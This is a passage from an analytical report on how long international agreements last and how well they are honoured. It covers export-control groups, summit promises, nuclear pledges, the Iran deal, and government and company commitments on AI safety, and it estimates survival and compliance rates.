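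The EU then found a way to add the blocked items to its common list. Its member states, not the Commission, decide what to control, and apart from cyber-surveillance equipment, the list follows what the export-control groups have agreed. In May 2025 the member states told the European Commission (2025) that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission treated these commitments as a basis for amending the list. The new entries cover quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, advanced computing chips and 3D printers. They include technologies that Russia had blocked, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

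The EU did this again in 2026. *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the latest update combines decisions taken in the groups with extra commitments that EU members accepted within Wassenaar, again including chipmaking equipment. The rules took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026) by the trade software company AEB. The 27 EU countries now apply common controls on items that the 42 Wassenaar members could not agree on.

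These workarounds can be read as evidence that Wassenaar has failed, because members could not adopt controls there on some of the most important new technologies. They can also be read as evidence that it is still useful for drafting rules. A 2026 SIPRI backgrounder points out that members had discussed quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing in Wassenaar before adopting controls nationally and in the EU.

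American participation has weakened too. SIPRI's backgrounder describes the United States as a leading member of all four main groups "until recently". In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contacts with foreign governments. The United States has used export controls to bargain in trade talks with China, and China has restricted exports of critical minerals in response to American measures, steps that neither government has to leave a group to take.

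### The Missile Technology Control Regime: reading the rules differently

The seven largest industrial democracies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Its strictest rules apply to Category I, which includes missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members agree to an "unconditional strong presumption of denial" for exports of these items and should depart from it only rarely. Governments decide case by case on exports of less capable systems and most components.

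Members can still disagree about how the MTCR's strong presumption of denial applies. In 1998 Britain and France agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates the Black Shaheen cruise missile. The United States objected that it belonged in Category I, since a missile with a heavy warhead can usually fly further with a lighter one. Britain and France considered the sale consistent with the guidelines and went ahead. The MTCR has no court or inspectorate to settle such disputes.

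Other exporters have designed weapons to fit the rules. Russia, an MTCR member since 1995, developed the BrahMos cruise missile with India and kept its range to about 290 kilometres, just under the limit. After India joined the MTCR in 2016, the two countries extended the range. The guidelines had limited the missile's range for years, but only slightly.

Large armed drones such as the US-made MQ-9 Reaper meet the Category I threshold, so the guidelines treat them like ballistic missiles. American officials argued that a slow aircraft that returns to base is a different kind of weapon, and complained that China, which is not a member, was selling armed drones to countries the United States had refused to supply. According to the Dutch think tank HCSS, the United States proposed in 2017 that members consider exports of aircraft flying slower than 650 kilometres an hour case by case.

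The members did not agree. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that the United States would apply a similar exception on its own, with a higher limit of 800 kilometres an hour, citing the discretion that the guidelines leave to each government. A few months later it notified Congress of a plan to sell armed drones to the United Arab Emirates, but the two governments never completed the sale. The Biden administration kept the new policy. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of advanced drones as it does those of crewed military aircraft.

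Critics argued that Russia or any other member could use the same method to loosen the rules on missiles. Defenders replied that refusing the sales had lost American companies customers without keeping armed drones out of the region. Both arguments may be right. Under a binding treaty with a clear prohibition, a government that wanted to sell would have had to withdraw or risk being accused of breach. The United States had to leave the INF Treaty before it could build the missiles the treaty banned, but it remained in the MTCR after changing its own reading of the rules.

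MTCR members have also found it harder to agree on decisions. Brockmann and Héau report that they failed to agree on a public statement in 2022 and 2023, and apparently could not agree on a chair for 2024–25. Russia would accept very few countries as chair of any group it belongs to, so Brazil led both the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group for much of the same period. The EU's 2026 update included list decisions that Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had made in 2025, but none from the MTCR, so the MTCR probably made no significant list changes that year.

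### The Nuclear Suppliers Group: an exemption and a disputed claim

India's test of a nuclear explosive in 1974 prompted the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The members' main rule for sales of reactors and fuel, which dates from 1992, requires a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to place all its nuclear facilities under international inspection before it can buy. India and Pakistan never joined the NPT and run military facilities that inspectors do not visit, so neither qualifies.

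In 2001 Russia became the first to test the rule, relying on an exception for safety emergencies to supply fuel to India's Tarapur reactors. It did so even though 32 of the NSG's 34 members at the time declared the shipment inconsistent with Russia's commitments. This is a rare case in which nearly all the members of an export-control group said publicly that another member had not followed the guidelines.

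In September 2008 the members granted India an exemption that let it buy nuclear fuel and reactors. The United States had lobbied hard for this after concluding a nuclear cooperation agreement with India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to hold out. In return, India promised to open its civilian reactors to inspectors and to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

Supporters of the change said that more of India's programme would come under inspection and that India had a good record of not passing on nuclear technology. Opponents said that the change gave a state outside the NPT the benefits of membership, and that India could save its own uranium for weapons if it imported fuel for its power stations. A record of compliance does not show that the rules changed, because a sale to India that would have broken the guidelines in August 2008 complied with them by October.

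**Chinese reactors for Pakistan.** China joined the NSG in 2004, when it was already helping Pakistan build reactors at Chashma. The 1992 rule exempts contracts a member signed before accepting the guidelines, and the other members understood that China would finish the second Chashma reactor and then stop. It then built two more at Chashma and two much larger ones near Karachi, and construction of another at Chashma began at the end of 2024. China says its earlier agreements with Pakistan cover the sales, but the United States and several other members disagree.

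International inspectors have access to all the Chinese-built power reactors in Pakistan. The dispute is about Pakistan's other nuclear facilities, which are closed to inspectors. Members have raised the matter at meetings, but China could veto any formal finding against it. Nobody has asked the group to exempt Pakistan as it exempted India. China has led the opposition to India's application for full membership.

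About seven members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have offered reactors abroad. Two of them, Russia and China, have made reactor or fuel sales that most other members dispute, which leaves about 71% of the reactor exporters with a clean record. The share is 96% if all 48 members are counted, but most of them do not export reactors. Both figures assume that no other member has made disputed sales and that the objections to the Russian and Chinese sales are correct.

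The NSG can still make technical changes. In 2023 its members failed for the second year in a row to agree on a public statement, but they agreed on new controls for equipment used to produce heavy water, which some reactors need. By the end of that year, the group had not admitted a new member for a decade.

### Working out the survival rate

By early December 2026 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had existed for about 51 years, the Missile Technology Control Regime for 39.7 and the Wassenaar Arrangement for 30.4. That is about 121 agreement-years in total, and none of the three had ended. The rule of three puts the annual ending rate below 3/121, or 2.5%, so such a group has at least a 78% chance of lasting ten years.

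COCOM closed after 44.25 years. Counting it with the surviving groups gives one ending in about 165 agreement-years, which is an ending rate of 0.6% a year and a ten-year survival rate of 94%. Because only one group has ended, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.02% to 3.4% a year, which puts ten-year survival between 71% and more than 99%.

| Groups and endings counted | Endings | Agreement-years | Annual rate | Chance of lasting ten years |
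|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSG, MTCR and Wassenaar | 0 | 121 | Below 2.5% | At least 78% |
| The same three and COCOM | 1 | 165 | 0.6% | 94% |
| The same three, COCOM and the Australia Group | 1 | 207 | 0.5% | 95% |
| The same three and COCOM, with the NSG's idle period counted as an ending | 2 | 153 | 1.3% | 88% |

The choice of founding date makes little difference. SIPRI's publications give both 1974 and 1975 as the NSG's founding year, and the group's members published their guidelines in 1978. Counting from 1978 leaves the upper bound at about 2.5%.

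Treating the NSG's idle years from 1978 to 1991 as an ending, and leaving them out of the total, has a larger effect, doubling the annual rate of endings to 1.3%. The group revived after the 1990 NPT review conference recommended stronger export controls. A forecaster who needs an agreement to operate continuously should use a survival estimate of 88%, and one who only needs it to be there when governments want it again can use 94%.

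Even 88% overstates the success of groups that have survived while failing at part of their job. Wassenaar counts as a full survivor in 2026, although for four years its members have been unable to add some of the most important new technologies to its control list.

No government has left the NSG, the MTCR or Wassenaar in roughly 4,000 member-years, counted from the dates on which members joined. The record is good but less remarkable than it sounds, because governments rarely leave multilateral treaties either. Schmidt's count implies an exit rate of about 0.04% a year for those treaties. At that rate, only one or two exits would be expected in 4,000 member-years, and there would be about a 20% chance of seeing none.

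Governments also have little reason to leave. The United States could export large drones, and China could build reactors in Pakistan, without withdrawing from any group. If Russia left Wassenaar, it would lose its veto over new controls, and the other members could adopt them without its consent. The consensus rule makes these groups difficult to change or dismantle. SIPRI's yearbook chapter *Dual-use and arms trade controls* found no significant effort to dismantle the existing arrangements in 2025, even as states increasingly acted alone or through other frameworks.

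### The compliance rate is unknown

Nobody can calculate a reliable compliance rate for these groups from public evidence, mainly because governments share denial notices with one another in confidence and publish few details of the licences they approve. Outsiders therefore cannot count how often one member undercut another. The MTCR is especially closed. SIPRI's *Adapting the MTCR for Current and Future Challenges* (2023) notes that MTCR members publish the guidelines and control list, but that press releases and occasional public appearances by the chair give little insight into their work.

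Even full access to the licensing files would not show how well the rules are followed, because the guidelines leave so much to national judgement. Each government decides for itself whether a missile sale is one of the "rare occasions" that the MTCR allows or a violation. A violation rate is therefore especially hard to calculate, because the denominator is missing and the number of violations is also open to dispute.

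Governments publish some licensing figures, but these do not measure compliance. According to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026), EU governments authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion in 2024 and denied 487 transactions. These figures cannot be combined into a refusal rate, because one is a value and the other a number of transactions. Even a refusal rate would not measure compliance, because officials might refuse few licences either because they are lax or because companies do not apply for licences they expect to be refused.

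Rankings of national export controls have a similar limit. The Peddling Peril Index, compiled by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, scores about 200 countries and territories on their laws, their enforcement and their wider commitment to preventing the spread of weapons. It can show that one country has a better system than another, but not whether a government followed the guidelines in a particular sale. A state with excellent laws can still approve a disputed sale. The United States, for example, has one of the most developed licensing systems in the world, but its drone export policy is among the most contested.

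In 2002 the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found that the four main export-control groups often lacked the basic information needed to judge whether their controls were working. Members reported licensing decisions late or incompletely, and did not always tell the others when they had put agreed controls into national law. This suggests that in 2002 even the members could not have calculated a compliance rate.

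Foreign parts found in Russian weapons are better evidence of how effective export controls are than of whether governments follow the rules. After a Russian attack in October 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russia had used 549 weapon systems containing nearly 103,000 foreign-made components, an average of about 190 each. They came from companies in the United States, China, Taiwan and several European countries, among others. Many such parts are ordinary electronics that no export-control group lists, and many reach Russia through traders in third countries. A government can therefore follow the groups' guidelines on every licence while its companies' products still end up in Russian drones.

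Outsiders can check only one of the members' duties, which is to put the agreed lists into their own law. The European Union does this for all 27 of its members at once. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records six updates to the EU list between 2021 and 2025, which kept it in line with the groups' decisions. Wassenaar's members finished their 2025 meeting on 4 December, and the resulting EU rules took effect on 20 November 2026, more than eleven months later. The delay was about the same for the decisions of December 2024. EU members therefore comply with this duty almost completely, but about a year late. This test does not cover how they apply the rules once they are law.

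## Do nonbinding arrangements last, and are they honoured?

Informal groups of states last about as long as formal organizations, and governments carry out, at least in part, most of what they promise at summits. Both findings are probably too favorable, because short-lived groups leave few records and many summit promises require little. The export-control groups are also nonbinding, but most nonbinding arrangements are looser, such as communiqués, banking standards, nuclear pledges that a president can make in a speech, and the declarations on AI that governments have issued since 2023.

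### Why governments choose this form

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes hard law as precise, legally binding rules that an outside body can interpret or enforce. Softer forms relax one or more of these features, so a nonbinding agreement can still be very precise. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran created no legal obligation, yet it ran to more than 100 pages and set an exact limit, in kilograms, on Iran's uranium stock.

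An informal text needs no ratification by a legislature, so ministers can agree on it quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that negotiators made the Iran deal a political commitment to avoid a vote in the US Senate. Governments can also revise an informal text at their next meeting, or keep part of it secret. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with an exchange of letters and a private American promise to remove missiles from Turkey. Both governments concealed the promise for years.

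Vabulas and Snidal argue in *Cooperation under Autonomy* (2020) that states guard their independence most closely on security. In their data, 32% of informal organizations deal mainly with security, compared with 4% of formal ones. So governments don't necessarily consider a subject minor when they choose a nonbinding arrangement, but they can drop such a promise about as easily as they made it.

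### What survival means for a text nobody can leave

A declaration lacks a treaty's parties, date of entry into force and usual withdrawal clause, so nobody can formally leave it and no registry records its end. In conference proceedings from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, Sogol Edriss Abadi advises against calling the American exit from the Iran deal a "withdrawal", because that is a term from treaty law.

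To judge whether a nonbinding arrangement has lasted, a forecaster can ask whether the group behind it still meets, whether members still repeat the promise, and whether they still act on it. The answers can differ, as the G20, a group of large economies, shows. From 2009 its leaders promised every year to reform fossil-fuel subsidies, but their 2025 declaration left the pledge out, according to IISD's *G20 Leaders Push Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability for Inclusive Growth*. The G20 still exists, and no government announced that it was abandoning the pledge. The International Energy Agency estimated that subsidies for using fossil fuels passed a trillion dollars worldwide in 2022, a record, so practice was already out of line with the promise three years before the leaders dropped it.

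An informal group can also drop a member without any procedure. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the other seven members of the G8 met without it and became the G7 again.

Informal groups of states last well. Vabulas and Snidal found 149 groups since 1815 in which senior officials from three or more states met repeatedly without a treaty or a permanent secretariat. By 2017, 94 of them were still informal, 36 had gained a treaty, a secretariat or both, and 19 (13%) had ended without a replacement. The equivalent share for formal organizations was 34% in the count they used. But informal groups are mostly younger and have had less time to end.

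An annual rate accounts for the difference in age. The 94 groups that were still informal had an average age of 19 years, or about 1,790 agreement-years in total. Nineteen deaths over that time would give an annual ending rate of 1.1% and a 90% chance of surviving ten years. The dataset's actual rate must be somewhat lower, because this total leaves out the years the other 55 groups existed. Ten-year survival for formal organizations was about 92%, so informality does not seem to have made these groups end sooner.

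That figure is too favourable for two reasons. Where no record showed when a group ended, Vabulas and Snidal counted it as dead only after ten years of inactivity, so a group that last met in 2010 would still have counted as alive in 2017. With a five-year rule, 18% had died, which puts ten-year survival at roughly 86%. They also acknowledge that the dataset probably overrepresents established groups that left records.

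### Summit promises score well, but many are easy

The longest compliance record for nonbinding promises comes from the University of Toronto, where researchers have scored G7 summits every year since 1996 and G20 summits since the first one in 2008. They list every promise in the leaders' documents, select some for scoring, and search public sources for what each member did before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The researchers then convert the average score S into a percentage:

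P = 50 × (S + 1).

The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives an average compliance score of 80%, and the *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) gives 70%. Partial compliance earns 50%, so these averages are not the share of promises that members kept. Counting the individual scores gives a stricter measure.

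| | G7, 2025 summit | G20, 2024 summit |
|---|---|---|
| Promises scored | 20 of 148 | 13 of 174 |
| Published average | 80% | 70% |
| Full compliance | 106 of 160 scores (66%) | 135 of 272 scores (50%) |
| Partial compliance | 45 (28%) | 112 (41%) |
| Failure or opposite action | 9 (6%) | 25 (9%) |

The G7 has done better than this in recent years, with 96% compliance for the 2023 summit and 92% for 2024. Its average over all summits and subjects is 78%. The G20's average is 71%, over 447 assessments of promises made between 2008 and 2024 (Kirton 2026, *G20@20 Review’s Recommendations and G20 Compliance*).

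Compliance scores vary by subject. In the G20, they range from 81% on macroeconomic policy to 60% on crime and corruption, apart from a 48% score on regional security that is based on a single assessment. In the G7, energy promises average 85%, according to *G7 France*, a volume published for the 2026 summit. Its climate and trade chapters report 74% and 70%, respectively.

The American scores suggest that whether a nonbinding promise is kept depends heavily on whether the government that made it is still in office. The United States scored 73% on the 2025 G7 promises but only 27% on the 2024 G20 promises, the lowest of any member, although the two scoring periods overlapped. President Biden had agreed to the G20 promises two months before leaving office, so that score mostly reflects the conduct of the Trump administration. President Trump had agreed to the G7 promises himself.

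The ambitious promises of the 1996 G7 summit scored 78% for compliance and the others 60%, although critics say that leaders get high scores by promising things that are easy to do. The figures come from *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance* (Kirton 2026), which sorts promises by their verbs, counting "adopt" or "implement" as ambitious and "reaffirm" or "continue" as not. By this measure, 14 of the 15 promises at the first summit in 1975 were ambitious, compared with about half in 1996 and 60% of the promises selected for scoring in 2025.

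Kirton reports an even wider gap for 2025, 78% for ambitious promises against 35% for the others. These figures are inconsistent with the published interim average of 75%, because twelve ambitious promises and eight others would average 61%.

A promise with a strong verb can still be easy to keep. All the G7 members, including the EU, earned full marks for a 2025 promise to "enhance border management and enforcement", which most of them had domestic reasons to do anyway. Wu and Kaur explain that researchers choose only promises that members can keep to some degree within a year, which may also raise the scores.

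In *Can You Trust G-7 Promises?*, the economists von Furstenberg and Daniels thought leaders had done better than cynics would expect but not nearly as well as they should. They gave the first fifteen summits an average score of about 32%, but their method differs from Toronto's, so the figure does not convert into a Toronto percentage.

### Basel: wide adoption, late and with exceptions

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators founded in 1974, sets standards for how much capital banks should hold against losses. Its decisions have no legal force, but members write them into their own rules. The first accord, in 1988, set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Company loans counted at 100% of their value and home mortgages at 50%, so a bank with $100 million of each had risk-weighted assets of $150 million and needed $12 million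 in capital.

More than 100 countries eventually adopted the 1988 standard, though most had no seat on the committee. The committee has since replaced the standard twice. If each version were counted as a separate agreement, two would have ended, even though the cooperation has lasted more than fifty years.

Unlike most nonbinding arrangements, Basel has a formal review of compliance. Since 2012 assessors from other members have compared each member's rules with the agreed text and published a grade, though the committee cannot impose penalties. In December 2014 they rated the United States "largely compliant" and the European Union "materially non-compliant", partly because EU law let banks hold less capital against some derivatives than the text required.

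Members also miss deadlines. In December 2017 they agreed on the last part of the third Basel accord and planned to apply it from January 2022, then postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. The EU applied most of it in January 2025, and Britain chose January 2027. American regulators had not finished their version at the end of 2025. Basel's record is excellent if a forecaster counts members that adopted the standards, but much worse if the forecaster counts only those that adopted them in full and on time.

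### Nuclear pledges made without a treaty

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. These pledges, the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, needed no negotiation or ratification. By a common estimate, the two countries withdrew about 17,000 weapons.

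The 1991 American and Soviet pledges to withdraw tactical nuclear weapons have lasted 35 years, longer than the INF Treaty, but there are no inspections or data exchanges to show how well Russia has kept them. The United States dismantled the last of its ground-launched warheads in 2003, but American officials have said since the 2000s that Russia kept some for its army. Congress has since ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, due in the 2030s. President George H. W. Bush pledged only that ships would not carry such weapons "under normal circumstances", so a later president could deploy them without admitting to a breach.

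**Nuclear testing.** The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers have stopped explosive tests. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. They refrain as a matter of policy, since the test-ban treaty has not entered into force. The treaty's monitoring network of about 300 stations already operates and would detect any sizeable explosion, but the United States has accused Russia and China of very small tests that the network could miss.

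By the end of 2025, the five states had gone a combined 162 or so state-years without a confirmed test. By the rule of three, each state's chance of resuming in a given year would be below 1.9%. That calculation treats the states as independent, but Russia has said it would test if the United States did. If the five would all resume together, the record is a single pause of about 29 years, and the upper bound rises to about 10% a year.

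An earlier pause in nuclear testing lasted less than three years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with almost no warning. The two pauses together cover about 32 years and include one ending, a rate of 3.1% a year. That rate implies a 73% chance that a pause lasts ten years, but the estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single ending.

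In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume nuclear testing, citing other countries' programmes. The US energy secretary then said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

### The Iran deal: one text, three possible endings

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015 was an agreement between Iran, six powers (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States) and the European Union. Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium for fifteen years. Those limits kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. In return, the others lifted sanctions in stages.

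Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked Iran's compliance with the nuclear deal from January 2016 and repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. Iran twice held slightly too much heavy water in 2016 and corrected the excess. The United States, whose compliance no inspectors checked, was the first government to break the deal, when it ended its participation in May 2018 and began to reimpose its sanctions. The deal required no notice of withdrawal, whereas the INF Treaty required six months.

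Iran kept to the uranium limits for about fourteen more months, then exceeded them in steps. In 2021 it suspended the stricter inspection rules it had accepted under the deal. By mid-2025, Abadi notes, it held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in July.

The deal had an unusual enforcement mechanism called snapback. A participant could notify the UN Security Council of serious non-compliance, and the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China called the move invalid.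 Snapback was the deal's strongest penalty, and it depended on a binding Security Council resolution.

| Event taken as the end | Date | Years after limits took effect |
|---|---|---|
| The United States stops taking part | May 2018 | 2.3 |
| Iran exceeds the uranium limits | July 2019 | 3.5 |
| UN sanctions return | September 2025 | 9.7 |

For a forecaster asking whether the deal restrained Iran's nuclear programme, 3.5 years is the most useful figure, because the 9.7 years include more than six in which the deal existed mostly on paper.

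Governments still choose informal texts for disputes like this one. In June 2026 Trump reached a ceasefire deal with Iran that also covered opening the Strait of Hormuz. It had 14 points on a page and a half (Kirton 2026, *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*).

### What governments have promised on AI

The main international texts on advanced AI since 2023 are nonbinding. Some contain promises by governments, some by companies, and the most recent contains both.

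| Text | Date | Who made the promises | Notable absences | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 – July 2024 | 16 companies | Chinese companies | None for most promises |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No leading AI power | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek and Alibaba | Safety frameworks by February 2025 |
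| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China | None |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | 62 countries, the EU and the African Union | United States, Britain | None |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | None |

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain, governments including the United States and China agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious harm. They said they would study the risks together, develop their own policies and keep meeting. They have met three times since, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The rest of the declaration contains almost no commitments that a government could clearly break, so a compliance rate can't be calculated for it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe the Bletchley and Seoul texts as signals of agreement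 that governments have not yet turned into institutions.

The AI meetings have continued, but their subject has changed. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* describes a shift from safety at Bletchley and Seoul to innovation and competition in 2025. The G7's own texts changed in the same way. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) found that 21 of the G7's 24 AI promises in 2018 dealt with risks, compared with about eight of the 47 in its 2025 AI statement.

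Kirton also reports that G7 members' compliance with their AI promises averages 92%, well above the 78% for all subjects. That average covers only the four promises that were assessed, out of 57 made between 2018 and 2024. One of the four, a 2019 promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", scored 100%. The 92% is therefore weak evidence of whether governments would keep a burdensome promise.

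The newest text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France launched on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", which leaves each signatory to decide when testing applies. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. It is too early to assess compliance, and any later assessment will need to score governments and companies separately because they control different things.

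### What companies have promised, and the 53% figure

The most detailed compliance study of any AI pledge covers companies. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the companies' commitments, which were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

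Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used outside testers. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found adequate evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the full team settled the rest.

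The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers learned in training that would let a thief run a copy of the model, and eleven scored zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment and its results section gives 22.9%, but only the 17% fits the company scores the paper describes.

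The study's main limit is that it counts undisclosed action as no action. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything. A company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it, perhaps for good security reasons, would score zero for that. So 53% is the share of promised steps that companies documented in public, and real compliance could be higher.

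Some of the scoring is generous, however. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any adequate step, even if the company also acted against the promise. Eight companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images. Leaving those scores out lowers the average to about 50%. The study also doesn't establish whether the promises changed what companies did, since a company could earn points for things it would have done anyway.

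Andersson Sundén and colleagues mention the 53% alongside the Bletchley and Seoul declarations as part of a pattern in which agreement is easy and implementation patchy. The pattern may be real, but the figure measures companies' disclosure and should not be used as the rate at which governments keep promises to one another. A company can change its policy without consulting anyone abroad, while a government may have to persuade its legislature or regulators but can also pass a law that makes its promise binding on companies.

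The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, stating which risks it would treat as intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, all among the 20 signatories. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework, but the 60% publication rate does not show whether the companies follow their frameworks.

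The companies can also rewrite them. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. No institution rules on alleged breaches. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a detailed safety report only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

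## How wide is the gap when the four records are put on one scale?

Dividing the number of endings by agreement-years allows a rough comparison of all four types. The table splits arms control in two because the nuclear limits between Washington and Moscow have a very different record from the worldwide weapons bans. Where no agreement has ended, the table gives a range from the favourable result implied by zero endings to the less favourable bound from the rule of three.

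| Type | Endings in agreement-years | Annual ending rate | Ten-year survival | Members that left | Compliance | What the compliance figure counts | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russian nuclear limits | 6 in 104 | 5.8% | 56% | 2 of 12 (17%) | 75% | Memberships without a serious violation | Complete, but only six treaties |
| Multilateral weapons bans | 0 in 391 | 0–0.8% | 93–100% | 6 of about 740 (0.8%) | 98.6% | Memberships without a serious violation | Famous treaties only, unevenly inspected |
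| Environmental treaties | 3 in 680 | 0.4% | 96% | 3 of about 590 (0.5%) | 100% | Kyoto participants that met their target | Hand-picked treaties |
| Export-control groups | 1 in 165 | 0.6% | 94% | 0 of 125 | | | Four groups, secret licensing |
| Nonbinding arrangements | 19 in 1,790 | 1.1% | 90% | | 56% | Summit promises fully kept | Many groups, some dates uncertain |

The empty cells have no defensible number, because export licensing is mostly secret and nobody records exits from informal groups.

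The US–Russian limits have by far the worst survival record. Both withdrawals were American, and all three serious violations were Soviet or Russian. The percentages count only two members for each of the six treaties, which is a simplification. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also took part in the INF Treaty and START I, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. Including them raises the number of memberships from 12 to 18 and compliance from 75% to 83%.

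The survival figure for the weapons bans covers eight treaties, but the exit figure covers only the nuclear, biological, chemical and landmine treaties, and the compliance figure covers only the first three of those. Five of the six exits were from the landmine treaty. The sixth was North Korea's disputed exit from the NPT, although the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies still includes North Korea in its count of 191 parties. Lithuania also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, which an article on ReliefWeb calls unprecedented. Adding that treaty and its roughly 110 members leaves the exit share at 0.8%.

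A low exit share does not mean members comply. Iran, for instance, has restricted inspections but stayed in the NPT. An analyst told the German broadcaster DW that staying in lets Iran keep other governments uncertain about its intentions, and that leaving would remove much of that uncertainty.

The environmental survival figure is based on 20 treaties, less than 1% of the more than 3,000 agreements that Mitchell, Andonova and colleagues counted in *What We Know (and Could Know) About International Environmental Agreements* (2020). The exit figure covers only the three climate treaties. It would rise to 0.7% with the pending American exit from the UN climate convention, which is due on 27 February 2027 according to E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty*.

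For nonbinding arrangements, the survival figure comes from informal groups of states, while the compliance figure comes from promises made at G7 and G20 summits. Vabulas and Snidal excluded bilateral relationships from their data, so the 90% ten-year survival figure does not cover pledges like the nuclear ones that Washington and Moscow exchanged in 1991. It does cover three export-control bodies, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group and the Zangger Committee. Removing them takes out about 108 agreement-years and lowers ten-year survival only to 89%.

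### Two rankings

Ten-year survival ranges from 56% for the US–Russian limits to 96% for the environmental treaties. Nearly all of that 40-point gap comes from the US–Russian limits. Environmental treaties, export-control groups and nonbinding arrangements are within six points of one another, and the weapons bans have done at least as well as the nonbinding arrangements.

Compliance runs from 56% for summit promises to 100% for Kyoto's participants, a spread of 44 points, but the order is different.

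| Place | Ten-year survival | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Environmental treaties (96%) | Environmental treaties (100%) |
| | Export-control groups (94%) | Weapons bans (98.6%) |
| | Nonbinding arrangements (90%) | US–Russian limits (75%) |
| Lowest | US–Russian limits (56%) | Nonbinding arrangements (56%) |
| No fixed place | Weapons bans (93–100%) | Export-control groups (no figure) |

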